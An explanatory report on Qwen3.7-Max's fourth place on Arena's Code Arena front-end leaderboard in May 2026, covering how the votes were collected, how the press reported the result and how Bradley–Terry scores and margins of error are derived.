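# Qwen3.7-Max in fourth place on the Code Arena leaderboard, May 2026

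## What was reported in May 2026

Qwen3.7-Max is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In late May 2026 it entered Code Arena's web development leaderboard in fourth place, with a score of 1,541. On Code Arena, AI models build web applications and users vote on the results. Every model above Qwen3.7-Max was a version of Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and models from OpenAI and Google ranked below it. News outlets in several countries reported the result within days. Some said the model placed fourth and others said second, and several added that no Chinese model had done as well before.

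Code Arena scores models on user votes rather than on a test with right answers. A user describes an application, two unnamed models each build a version, and the user picks one. Arena, the company that runs the platform, converts the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score.

### The companies and their models

Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and older articles use those names. Local AI Master (2026), an independent guide, describes all three as the same project. The company runs separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web search and other uses, and a model can rank high on one and low on another. Code Arena dates from November 2025. In January 2026 its ranking appeared as LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), with 34 models and 95,449 votes. It had grown to 85 models and 352,929 votes by 5 June, according to a snapshot from Arena (2026).

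Alibaba, best known for online shopping and cloud computing, develops the Qwen family of models and uses "Max" for the flagship of each generation. Qwen3.7-Max was the third flagship in three months, after versions 3.5 and 3.6. Customers can use it only over the internet, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists it under "API access". Qwen3.7-Max's main Chinese rivals on the leaderboard were GLM-5.1 from Z.ai (Zhipu) and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters.

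Anthropic's strongest models on the leaderboard in May were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Arena gives a separate entry to a model's thinking variant, which is set to reason at length before it answers, so one Claude model can take two places. The American competitors that the news reports mention most are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### From preview to headlines

On 14 May, before Alibaba officially released its new model, Arena added a preview version, "qwen3.7-max-preview", to its text and vision leaderboards (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It did not add the preview to Code Arena.

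Alibaba then released the model on 20 May at its annual cloud computing summit. *阿里发布千问旗舰模型Qwen3.7-Max* (2026), published that day by the Chinese technology site 站长之家, reports that the model ranked first among Chinese models on Arena's overall blind-vote leaderboard. This ranking is easily confused with the model's Code Arena place, a separate result that came several days later.

At launch, Alibaba presented the model as able to work on long tasks with little supervision, for up to 35 hours and more than 1,000 tool calls (requests to outside software), without getting worse. The claim was based on one demonstration, in which the model rewrote low-level code for a chip it had not encountered in training. It ran 432 trial evaluations and made 1,158 tool calls, and the finished code ran about ten times as fast as a standard reference version. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from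 the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that this was an internal test that independent benchmarks had not yet confirmed. Some later press reports mentioned the demonstration alongside the Code Arena rank, although the rank comes from votes unrelated to the demonstration.

Code Arena voters judged a version labelled "qwen3.7-max-20260517", which suggests a build of 17 May. If so, the votes behind the first published score came in over about a week. 陳's report for the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, *中國AI史上第一次！阿里巴巴Qwen3.7-Max殺入全球程式設計榜前四 前方僅剩Claude*, gives the model's score as of 24 May as 1,541 points from about 1,522 votes. The Code Arena changelog entry followed on 25 May. Votes normally come before the entry because a new model has to collect a certain number of them before it appears on a leaderboard, as *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's weekly digest of Arena's rankings, explains.

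Arena announced the result on X on 26 May. According to the copy in traeai's *Qwen3.7 Max (20250517) debuts at #4 in Code Arena*, a page on a Chinese aggregator, Arena described the model as "on par with Claude Opus 4.6 on agentic web development tasks". ("Agentic" here means that the model works through several steps and uses tools instead of writing out one answer.) Arena also called Alibaba the top-ranked Chinese lab on the board, ahead of GLM-5.1. The post mistakenly gives "20250517" instead of "20260517", and copies repeat the wrong year.

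Alibaba's Qwen team then quoted Arena's post in a shorter one, writing that the model had "just hit #4 on Code Arena", as reproduced in traeai's *Qwen3.7-Max just hit #4 on Code Arena* (2026). Press reports ran from 26 May, when the Chinese business outlet TMTPost covered the result, to at least 28 May, when the American trade site eWeek did.

The ranking can therefore be dated to 24 May for the votes, 25 May for the entry, 26 May for Arena's announcement or 27 May for Alibaba's. Articles tend to give whichever date their writer saw first. The Technology Express' *Alibaba’s Qwen3.7-Max Becomes World’s Second-Best AI Coding Model*, for instance, refers to rankings updated on 26 May. Time zones can also shift a date by a day. The copy of Alibaba's post is time-stamped 1:23 a.m. on 27 May, when it was still 26 May a few zones to the west. Epoch AI dates the model's release to 19 May and *Qwen3.7-Max,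 China’s latest top model*, another DeepLearning.AI article, dates it to 20 May, probably because morning in China is the previous evening in the United States.

There had been a similar lag with the preview. Arena's changelog lists it under 14 May, but Alibaba Cloud's post about the Qwen3.7 previews is dated 19 May in the copy in traeai's *Qwen3.7预览版登陆竞技场,阿里视觉排名升至第五* (2026).

### The top of the table

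Arena's changelog lists names and dates but no scores, and the news reports give only parts of the ranking. Most of the top of the table can still be reconstructed, though some positions are less certain than others.

The fourth place and the score of 1,541 are secure, since reports in several languages agree on them and Arena itself announced the rank. 陳 puts the thinking variant of Claude Opus 4.6 third and Claude Opus 4.7 above it. That leaves the first two places for the two Opus 4.7 entries, which is consistent with snapshots from before and after. On 27 April a mirror of the leaderboard at AITNTNews (2026) had the thinking variant of Opus 4.7 first with 1,571 points and the ordinary version second with 1,565. Arena's snapshot of 5 June gives the thinking variant 1,567, and no model in that snapshot scores higher. The snapshot shows only the best-scoring model at each price level, but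 this always includes the overall leader.

An Anthropic model also took fifth place. 陳 reports that Qwen3.7-Max was the only model in the top five from another company, and VietTimes' *Mô hình AI của Alibaba bứt phá vào nhóm dẫn đầu*, a Vietnamese retelling of a South China Morning Post article, also gives the other four places to versions of Claude. Neither names the fifth-place model, but it was probably the ordinary version of Opus 4.6, since Arena chose that model for its comparison.

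The lower places are less well supported. They come from Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.7-Max vs Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI courses. The post cites Arena's changelog for the scores, although the changelog cannot be their source, and rounds most of them. Other sources support parts of the post. It reports that Opus 4.7 led Qwen3.7-Max by 24 points, which implies a score of 1,565 for Opus 4.7, close to Arena's own figure a week later. Arena's announcement named GLM-5.1 as the Chinese model that Alibaba had passed, which is consistent with GLM-5.1 ranking above Kimi K2.6. TMTPost's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max Rises to Global Second in AI Programming Benchmark* (2026) confirms that all four models scored below Alibaba's, but not in what order.

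| Place | Model | Company | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7, thinking variant | Anthropic | about 1,565 to 1,570 | AITNTNews for April, Arena for June |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,565 in late April | AITNTNews; place inferred |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking variant | Anthropic | not reported | 陳 |
| 4 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 1,541 | traeai for the rank, 陳 for the score |
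| 5 | A Claude model, probably Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | not reported | 陳, VietTimes; version inferred |
| 6 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | about 1,525 | Build Fast with AI |
| 8 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | about 1,510 | Build Fast with AI |
| 10 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | about 1,495 | Build Fast with AI |
| 11 | GPT-5.5 (xHigh) | OpenAI | about 1,480 | Calculated from a gap in Build Fast with AI |

The gaps between neighbouring models were small, and Qwen3.7-Max's score, based on about 1,500 votes, had a margin of error of similar size. "GPT-5.5" in a headline could refer to either of two Code Arena entries. Arena added the model on 27 April at a "high" reasoning setting and again on 14 May at "xHigh", the second time inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps).

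Qwen3.7-Max's score fell to 1,537 by 5 June and to 1,530 by 19 June, so an article that quotes either figure may have been correct when it was written. Arena also added Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and in the 19 June snapshot from Arena (2026) GLM-5.2 was ahead of Qwen3.7-Max with 1,593 points. Alibaba had therefore been the top-ranked Chinese lab for a little over three weeks at most. It later released a successor, Qwen3.8-Max, which Fortune (2026) covered in early August. By the last week of November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the front-end leaderboard with 1,822 points, according to IT之家, and Alibaba's best entry, Qwen4 Max, was ninth with 1,752.

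### Fourth or second

Qwen3.7-Max ranked fourth among models on the Code Arena leaderboard, and Alibaba ranked second among companies, because the three models that scored higher were all Anthropic's.

Arena, Alibaba and most of the press ranked individual models, which put Qwen3.7-Max fourth. The eWeek article *Alibaba’s Qwen Beats OpenAI, Google in AI Coding Rank* (Jungco, 2026) gives fourth place and attributes it to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2016. TMTPost ranked companies, and its text says that Alibaba had become the second-highest-ranking provider of large models, but its headline and opening sentence wrongly say that the model came second. The Technology Express went further in its headline and called Qwen3.7-Max the world's second-best AI coding model. No count of models puts it second, because even if the thinking variants are merged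 with their ordinary versions, it comes third, behind Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

Arena ranks both models and labs, so the two kinds of rank are easy to confuse. A week earlier, it had reported that a preview of Qwen3.7-Plus, a sister model, ranked sixteenth on the vision leaderboard and made Alibaba the fifth-ranked lab. Alibaba Cloud's post used the higher rank: "Alibaba now #5 in Vision."

### What the "coding leaderboard" ranked

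Arena defines the leaderboard as a ranking for front-end web development, which means building the part of a website or application that users see and operate. Its announcement used the full name, "Code Arena: Frontend", and limited the comparison with Claude to web development. Alibaba's post left out both qualifications, and later coverage described the ranking as covering coding in general. Feedbagel's summary page, *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max ranks 4th globally in coding benchmark*, quotes an opening line, apparently from the South China Morning Post, saying that the model "clinched a top-tier spot on a major global coding leaderboard". 陳 called it a global programming ranking and relayed a view that Code Arena is the toughest test of real coding ability.

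Arena's own wording contributed to the wider reading of the ranking. Its changelog entry for 25 May uses only the name "Code Arena leaderboard", and the ranking page is labelled "Overall", meaning front-end work overall. Build Fast with AI wrote that the votes also covered back-end tasks, debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), which does not match Arena's description. Jungco was more careful in its article than in its headline. The article names the WebDev leaderboard, describes the tasks as building web apps, and adds that Alibaba had not overtaken OpenAI or Google across AI in general.

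Front-end work includes substantial programs. Jungco lists dashboards, browser games and multi-file applications. But Arena had no separate leaderboard until 28 July for full-stack development, which also covers the server and database behind the page.

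## What voters see and choose between on Code Arena

One Code Arena user asked for a working copy of the Windows 95 desktop, with draggable windows, a start menu, a taskbar clock, desktop icons and "proper z-index stacking". The z-index setting determines which of two overlapping elements on a web page appears in front. Arena published the request as an example of what people build on the platform. Each vote is based on a battle, a comparison of two unnamed models. In a battle over this request, voters would see the icons and taskbar at a glance, but they would have to move windows around to find faults in the stacking.

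### From the request to the vote

The user types the request once, and Code Arena sends it to two models, shown on screen as Option A and Option B. Both work as agents. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the post that launched the platform in November 2025, each model interprets the request, plans its steps and carries them out with tools named create_file, read_file and edit_file. For the Windows 95 desktop, a model might create a page with the taskbar and icons, add a script that moves the windows, then reread the script and edit the part that puts the active window in front. Code Arena logs every action and saves successive versions of the files.

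The user can watch the tool calls as they happen and see the application appear on the screen while the model is still building it. A voter can therefore notice that one model finished well before the other, although speed is not one of Arena's stated criteria.

Arena has given differing accounts of what else a model could do in May 2026. LMArena listed a tool for running commands in one passage of the launch post and left it out of another. In the analysis that contains the Windows 95 request, Arena wrote that models increasingly had tools for running code and reaching the web. But when the full-stack version came out in July, Arena presented web search and running commands as new, and described the earlier Code Arena as "solely a frontend prototyping tool". A trial may explain the difference, since Arena was already experimenting with databases and back ends by 17 April. It is safest to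 assume that for most of the votes on Qwen3.7-Max, the models were building front ends with file tools.

When both models have finished, the user can try each application in a live preview, here by dragging one window over another, opening the start menu and checking that the clock runs. The user can also read the source code, browse the project's files and share a link. A follow-up request, such as one for a working Notepad, goes to the same two models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the two models stay in place until the user votes, and that Arena then draws new ones. One vote may therefore cover a single attempt or several rounds of revision.

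The voting options appear only after the user has opened both previews. Arena gives this rule in instructions dated 3 July 2026, so the rule may be newer than the votes on Qwen3.7-Max. Users don't have to test the applications before voting, and a user who opens both desktops without moving a window will miss a stacking fault.

Previews matter most to people who cannot judge code by reading it. In February, a self-described "low-coder" commented on Arena's launch page on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that they would need a preview to tell which of two results was better. Code Arena had offered live previews since November, so the commenter had either overlooked them or found them missing from the new multi-file version.

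Arena's instructions describe the vote as a choice of the preferred response but do not list the buttons. Code Arena's predecessor, WebDev Arena, offered four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. In their paper *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that users picked a winner in about 74% of votes, declared a tie in 8% and rejected both applications in 18%. They traced the rejections to code that did not compile or that used libraries that did not exist. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare written answers, users picked a winner in only 68% of votes. The researchers concluded that two web applications are easier to tell apart than two texts.

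Since 12 May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from people who had opened a direct chat with one model. It converted 10% of such sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. These users can choose A, choose B or skip, and Arena discards the skips. Arena found that they favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from a model by the same maker. It corrected for both effects on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Its announcement does not mention Code Arena in this connection, so it is unclear how many such votes, if any, went into Qwen3.7-Max's score.

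The models' names appear immediately after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. Votes in Side by Side, a separate mode where people choose the two models themselves, do not count. The name shown may be a codename, because companies submit unreleased models for testing under aliases. If voting on Qwen3.7-Max began before its release, some of its first voters may have had no way of knowing, even after voting, which company's model they had chosen.

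### One vote for several qualities

LMArena lists three criteria for voters. Functionality is whether the application does what it is supposed to do, usability is whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive, and fidelity is whether it matches the design or behaviour the user requested. Elsewhere in the same post, LMArena says voters also assess design, taste and aesthetics.

According to Arena's guide to battle mode, users cast one vote for the response they prefer. Arena's *How It Works* likewise tells users to choose their preferred response, and the leaderboard has a single score for each model. The post also describes each model as "scored on three axes", which sounds as if voters gave three marks, but the criteria are best understood as things a voter might consider before casting that one vote.

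Suppose Option A reproduces the look of Windows 95 exactly but lets the active window slip behind the others, while Option B handles the windows correctly but has the wrong colours. One user might choose A for its appearance and another B because it works. Both votes count equally, and neither records the voter's reason. A model can climb the leaderboard by making fewer errors or by producing better-looking designs, and nobody can tell from its score how much each contributed.

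Taste probably has more influence when a request is short. The median request on WebDev Arena was 11 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and three quarters were no longer than 29, according to Vichare and colleagues. A person who types "Build a simple chess game" has specified almost nothing about layout, colour or controls, so the voter has little to check the result against. The model makes those choices and the voter reacts to them. The Windows 95 request is more demanding because it lists features and many people remember the original.

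### Who votes

Anybody can vote. Arena's FAQ lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but does not give the proportions. Arena presents this mix as a strength because it wants evaluations to reflect more than expert opinion. It has reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. Code Arena had 391,241 votes in mid-June, and the people who come to build web applications may differ a good deal from those who come to chat.

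The requests give some evidence of voters' expertise. "Z-index" is a web developer's term, and whoever asked for proper stacking probably knew what to check. Another published request, for a browser extension with "a fully animated cyberpunk UI for whole Google Drive" and a button to download the file for the extension store, reads more like a hobbyist's project. A request for an app that plots a function beside its first and second derivatives could have come from a student or a teacher. Hobbyists and developers can both tell whether a button works, but only a developer is likely to open the source view and object to how the model organised the code.

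In November 2025 Arena introduced a text ranking based on the 5.5% of text prompts that it classed as expert-level for their specificity and depth of reasoning. Arena selects these prompts for the expertise they require rather than for who wrote them, so a professional's casual question would not qualify.

Voters on Code Arena normally judge the results of their own requests. When Arena launched its video leaderboards in August 2025, it noted that these were the first on which people other than the prompt's author could vote. Judging their own requests gives voters an advantage over an outside panel, because the person who asked for the Windows 95 desktop knows what they had in mind, including whatever they left out of the request. But no second person checks the verdict, so if the author votes carelessly or overlooks a fault, the vote stands unless it fails Arena's general filters for suspicious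 voting.

### Single pages and multi-file applications

Early Code Arena sessions often produced a single HTML page. A small application can fit in one such page, with HTML for its content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour. Larger applications usually have many files, and developers often write them with React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces from reusable components.

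LMArena announced in November 2025 that multi-file React applications were coming, and Arena launched them on Product Hunt on 13 February 2026. On 26 February, Arena split the web development leaderboard into two categories. The HTML category ranks models on what they build within a single document. The React category ranks them on multi-file applications, including how they structure components, move users between pages (routing), track changing information (state) and keep the files consistent.

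The Windows 95 desktop could fall into either category. As a single page, it would have one script controlling every window. In React, the taskbar, the start menu and the windows might each have their own file, and these files would all need the same information about which windows are open and which is in front. If the taskbar and window files use different names for the same window, clicking the taskbar does nothing. A single-page build offers fewer chances for such mistakes, and a model that does well on one kind of task may do less well on the other.

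Qwen3.7-Max's fourth place comes from the overall ranking, which takes in both categories. The news reports do not give its place in either one.

### What people ask for

After filtering, Arena analysed more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts from a five-month period. It used software to group similar prompts, then refined the groups until they were easy to understand, covered most user requests, were large enough for reliable rankings and did not overlap too much. Arena introduced the resulting seven categories on 8 May 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, a little over two weeks before Qwen3.7-Max entered the leaderboard.

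| Category | What it covers | A published request |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-Based Design | Sites and apps modelled on a known product or interface | The Windows 95 desktop |
| Brand, Marketing & Informational Websites | Company sites, landing pages, portfolios, blogs, documentation | An animation of padel, a racket sport, for a site's main page |
| Data & Analytics Applications | Dashboards, admin panels, trackers, internal tools | A cryptocurrency tracker with price charts and sample holdings |
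| Consumer Product & Platform Applications | Shops, marketplaces, chat, booking and streaming apps | The cyberpunk redesign of Google Drive |
| Gaming | Browser games with rules, goals and scoring | Chess with legal-move highlighting, checkmate detection and an optional computer opponent |
| Simulations | Models in which users change inputs and watch the effect | A plot of a function and its two derivatives |
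| Content Creation & Editing Tools | Drawing tools, logo makers, image and layout editors | A colour theory app with a contrast checker |

Reference-Based Design is the largest category, with roughly 29% of prompts, and Simulations has about 15.3%. Arena does not give the other five shares in its text. The seven shares need not add up to 100%, because one prompt can belong to several categories. For example, a dashboard modelled on a well-known product counts under both Reference-Based Design and Data & Analytics Applications.

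Much of Code Arena consists of imitation, as the size of its largest category shows. A model trained on a lot of material about Windows 95 or a popular website has an advantage there, and voters can compare the result with something familiar. Clones were also common on WebDev Arena, partly because the site suggested them. The five most frequent requests there, made about 16,000 times in total, were for copies of a code editor, WhatsApp, Hacker News and a Twitter profile page, and for a game of chess. Vichare and colleagues found that a large share of the votes came from sample prompts on the main screen. Removing the repeats cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the order of the models, which suggests that the repetition had not distorted that ranking much.

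Arena reports that marketing sites, data applications and consumer apps make up a growing share of requests on Code Arena, while the share of games and simulations is shrinking. A model's overall score depends partly on this mix, because models rank differently across categories. Each category also has only a fraction of a new model's votes. If Qwen3.7-Max's roughly 1,522 votes followed the general pattern, about 440 came from requests for reference-based designs and about 230 from requests for simulations.

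### From WebDev Arena to Code Arena

WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, also showed people two applications and asked for a vote, but the models worked under much tighter constraints. Each model wrote its application in a single file, using React and the Next.js framework, and returned the code in a fixed format with a title, a description and a list of the software the application needed.

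The constraints could override the user's request. In his blog post *WebDev Arena*, the developer Simon Willison describes a request that began "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript". Both models built React applications anyway, following the platform's hidden instructions. Willison concluded that the site was really a benchmark for React, TypeScript (a stricter form of JavaScript) and Tailwind (a toolkit for styling pages).

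Vichare and colleagues also ran three models with and without the fixed format, one of them at two reasoning settings, and every version scored 13 to 89 points higher without it. The smaller gains were about the size of their margins of error, but the largest, for a Gemini model, far exceeded its margin. For comparison, about 16 points separated Qwen3.7-Max from GLM-5.1 in May 2026. How a platform has models deliver their code can evidently change their scores by the equivalent of several places in the ranking.

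On Code Arena, models use tool calls and edit their work repeatedly instead of giving a single fixed answer. The request, the building, the preview and the vote now all happen on Arena's own system. LMArena carried over no votes from the old leaderboard because they came from a different environment with different scoring and assumptions. The new leaderboard replaced the old one on 12 November 2025. By 16 December it had 66,698 votes on 31 models, according to LMArena's page for that day, and the old one was still online at a separate address.

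Starting again was reasonable because votes should be combined into one score only if they measure the same ability. Producing one React file in a single attempt is a different task from planning, writing and correcting a project with tools. Adding more than 100,000 old votes would have scored established models partly on a task that newer models were never tested on.

The same argument applies, with less force, to later changes. Code Arena added multi-file applications in February and was testing full-stack ones by April, but the vote total kept growing without another restart. Conditions also differ slightly between models. Since 12 March, Arena has listed some OpenAI models, later including GPT-5.5, that run inside the Codex harness. LMArena promised at launch to measure how each interface change affects voting and to compensate for the effect before updating the leaderboard. Such a correction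 addresses changes in how people vote, but it doesn't make a vote on a single page evidence of how well a model builds a multi-file application.

### What to find out about any voting leaderboard

It helps to know what the models had to do, who voted, what choices the voters had and what was hidden from them before reading the ranks on a leaderboard like this. These details vary even among the leaderboards of a single company. "Arena's coding ranking" could mean the front-end leaderboard on which Qwen3.7-Max came fourth, the coding category of the text leaderboard, the Image-to-WebDev leaderboard that opened in April 2026, or the full-stack one that followed in July. A model can rank differently on each.

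A leaderboard's voters can change even if its name doesn't. Arena's video rankings at first included votes from members of its Discord community who had not written the prompts. After moving the service to its own website, Arena let only the person who wrote the prompt vote, and in March 2026 it merged the two kinds of vote into one ranking. The voting options also differ, and a user who can reject both results is answering a different question from one who has to pick a winner or skip. Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, uses both preference votes and user behaviour, such as whether users download a file or ask the model to try again.

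Code Arena hides the models' names until the user votes. On the video leaderboards, voters originally saw the names once a clip had received two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before that point. Arena releases some of its data, including the prompts, pairings and outcomes, but withholds the full conversation logs. An outsider can use that data to see which model won a battle over a Windows 95 desktop, but would need the applications themselves to judge whether the voter chose well.

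## How votes become a score, and how firm fourth place was

By 24 May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max had taken part in about 1,522 battles on Code Arena. Arena used the votes from these battles, and several hundred thousand votes on other models, to calculate the score of 1,541 points that put it fourth. The score had a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Given that margin, Qwen3.7-Max's leads over Gemini 3.5 Flash and over GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's own software were larger than chance would explain, but its lead over GLM-5.1, the next Chinese model, was too small to rule out chance.

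### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one number for its strength and predicts results from the difference between two such numbers. If model A has the score a and model B has the score b, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

When the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. When the scores are close, every seven points of lead add about one percentage point to A's chance of winning. Most of the gaps at the top of the May leaderboard were small enough for this approximation to hold.

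In its technical account of the method, Arena describes the score calculation as a logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting outcomes with two possible results. It finds the scores that would have made the votes actually cast most likely. Leaving aside any weighting of the votes, each model's predicted number of wins under those scores equals the number it really won.

Suppose three models play 100 battles per pair, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 60 times. The first two results suggest that A is about 70 points above B and B is about 70 points above C. That would put A about 141 points above C, and A should have won 69 of their battles instead of 60. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the calculation puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. A's predicted wins are then 57 against B and 63 against C, which add up to the 120 it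 actually won.

News reports usually call the result an "Elo" score, after the chess rating system. Elo uses the same curve as Bradley–Terry but updates both players' ratings after every game, by an amount that depends on a setting the organiser chooses, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, whose ability changes. A fixed build such as qwen3.7-max-20260517 does not change, so early votes are as informative as late ones. *Text Arena (Coding)*, Epoch AI's page about Code Arena's predecessor, explains that Bradley–Terry scores can use all the results at once.

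The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on the settings users chose. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best choice for large datasets with a similar number of comparisons for each model. Code Arena's dataset is large, but the number of votes per model varies widely. In a table from early September 2026, Arena lists one model with 228 votes and another with 27,805.

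Since July 2025, Arena has corrected for this imbalance by weighting votes in inverse proportion to how often each pair of models has met, according to its changelog. If one pair has met 400 times and another 100, each vote on the second pair counts four times as much. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the result, but it also makes the scores less certain, because more of each score depends on fewer votes.

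Any two models may face each other in very few battles. The leaderboard had 85 models in early June. If Arena had spread Qwen3.7-Max's 1,522 battles evenly over the others, it would have faced each one about 18 times. Eighteen votes can't show which of two closely matched models is better, because the share of wins would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 therefore probably depended mostly on how the two did against other models.

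### What 1,541 points means

Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that the scores, which have no fixed maximum, look like chess ratings. It calls this step "purely cosmetic". Adding 5,000 instead would have given Qwen3.7-Max 5,541 points without changing any predictions, because every rival's score would have risen by the same amount.

For the same reason, a percentage difference between two scores is meaningless. Build Fast with AI describes the gap of roughly 84 points between first and eleventh place as "about 5%". Without the added 1,000 points, the same gap would be about 15%. An expected win rate is more useful, and by the formula the first-placed model should beat the eleventh in about 62 of 100 battles.

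*Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to a statistics package, ranks academic journals by treating citations between them as wins and losses. It leaves out a journal's citations of itself because Bradley-Terry abilities are relative. A model on Code Arena also has a score only because it has been compared with other models, directly or through a chain of shared opponents. Scores from two leaderboards can't be compared, even if both are Arena's, so a model with 1,541 points for text and 1,500 for web development is not necessarily better at text.

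### Ties

The formula covers only wins and losses, so a tie is usually counted as half a win for each side. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to average 0.64 wins per battle, so a tie, which gives it only 0.5, pulls the two scores slightly closer together.

WebDev Arena's users rejected both results more than twice as often as they chose a tie. If the calculation treats a rejection as half a win for each side, two broken applications have the same effect on the scores as two excellent ones, and a model that often fails loses little when its opponents also fail.

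*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) tested ways to improve on the Bradley–Terry model using Chatbot Arena votes. Two methods from the 1960s and 1970s add ties to the model, but their predictions of ties had errors of more than 10%. The paper's own method allows some pairs of chatbots to tie more readily than others. It cut the error in fitting ties by a factor of about 100 and also improved the predictions of wins and losses. Arena's published leaderboard code uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, with an extension for other influences on votes, such as the style of an answer.

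Ties probably narrow the gaps between scores more than they change the order of the models. They also affect how to read a predicted win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, "54 wins in 100" includes half the ties, so the number of outright wins would be lower.

### The published code and the margin of error

*Arena-Rank* is LMArena's open-source ranking software, which the company describes as the code behind all of its leaderboards. A user can turn a set of votes into a table of scores with about a dozen lines of code. Reproducing Qwen3.7-Max's score of 1,541 would also require the Code Arena votes cast up to 24 May.

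The software's sample output shows how the margin of error is calculated. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124.07, with a variance of 10.85 and limits of 1,117.61 and 1,130.53. The square root of the variance is the standard error, 3.29 points. Multiplying it by 1.96, the factor for a 95% confidence interval, gives 6.46, the distance from the score to either limit. If people repeated the whole vote many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce.

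Arena used to estimate these intervals by repeatedly drawing thousands of votes at random from the ones it had, recalculating the scores each time and measuring how much they varied. In July 2025 it replaced this slow procedure with a direct formula and found that the two gave nearly the same intervals. Both methods account only for chance in which votes came in. The interval would be no wider if voters as a group preferred attractive pages that didn't work properly.

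### How Arena derives the rank

Arena prints two kinds of rank. The raw rank is simply a model's position when all the models are in order of score, and no two models share one. The rank spread gives the best and worst rank that the model could have in view of everyone's confidence intervals. Arena defines the two ends as follows:

- The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above this model's interval.
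- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

These rules applied in May 2026. LMArena had announced them by November 2025, and its leaderboard for 11 December has a rank-spread column. A help page that Arena (2026) updated on 17 March explains the same columns. "Fourth" in May therefore meant the fourth-highest score, however small the gap to the model above.

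Qwen3.7-Max's later figures illustrate the rules. Arena's early September table omits the models' names, but one row fits Qwen3.7-Max. It lists a closed-weight Alibaba model that accepts up to a million tokens at a time, ranked 38th with 8,364 votes and a score of 1,517, plus or minus 8. The model's score interval ran from 1,509 to 1,525. Thirty-two models had intervals entirely above 1,525, so its best possible rank was 33rd. Another nine had intervals that reached above 1,509, so its worst possible rank was 42nd. These ranks match the spread Arena printed, 33 to 42.

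The rank spread is deliberately cautious. A model would reach its best rank only if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom of theirs, which is unlikely. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, so some pairs count as tied even though the votes favour one model fairly strongly.

### How wide the margin was in May

陳 called Qwen3.7-Max's confidence interval extremely narrow but did not give it. Arena's snapshots of 5 June and 19 June show the score without a plus-or-minus figure. Readers therefore have to estimate the May figure, which they can do in several ways.

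One way to estimate the margin of error is to calculate it from the number of votes, 1,522. For a model that wins about half of its battles, the standard error of the share of wins is 0.5 divided by the square root of 1,522, or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.5 percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about seven points of score, so the margin is about 17 points. The margin is slightly wider for a model with a more lopsided record, at about 19 points if it wins 70% of the time.

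Other entries with about as many votes confirm the estimate. In the table for 12 February 2026, Arena printed ±17 for a model with 1,537 votes, ±17 for one with 1,625 and ±16 for one with 1,691. LMArena's table for 16 December 2025 has ±15 for three models with 1,640 to 1,725 votes. The margins in the September table are slightly wider, at ±16 to ±20 for models with around 1,500 votes.

In its technical account, Arena says that it multiplies the strengths by 400 but does not say whether they use base 10, as in chess, or the natural logarithm. The printed figures show that they use base 10, because with natural logarithms, 1,522 votes would give a margin of about 40 points, more than twice what Arena prints. Converting Arena's scores into win rates therefore requires base 10.

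Qwen3.7-Max's September margin of ±8 at 8,364 votes provides another check. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve it. At 1,522 votes, it would have been about ±19. The May margin was therefore probably 17 points, perhaps one or two more, and the true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 1,524 to 1,558.

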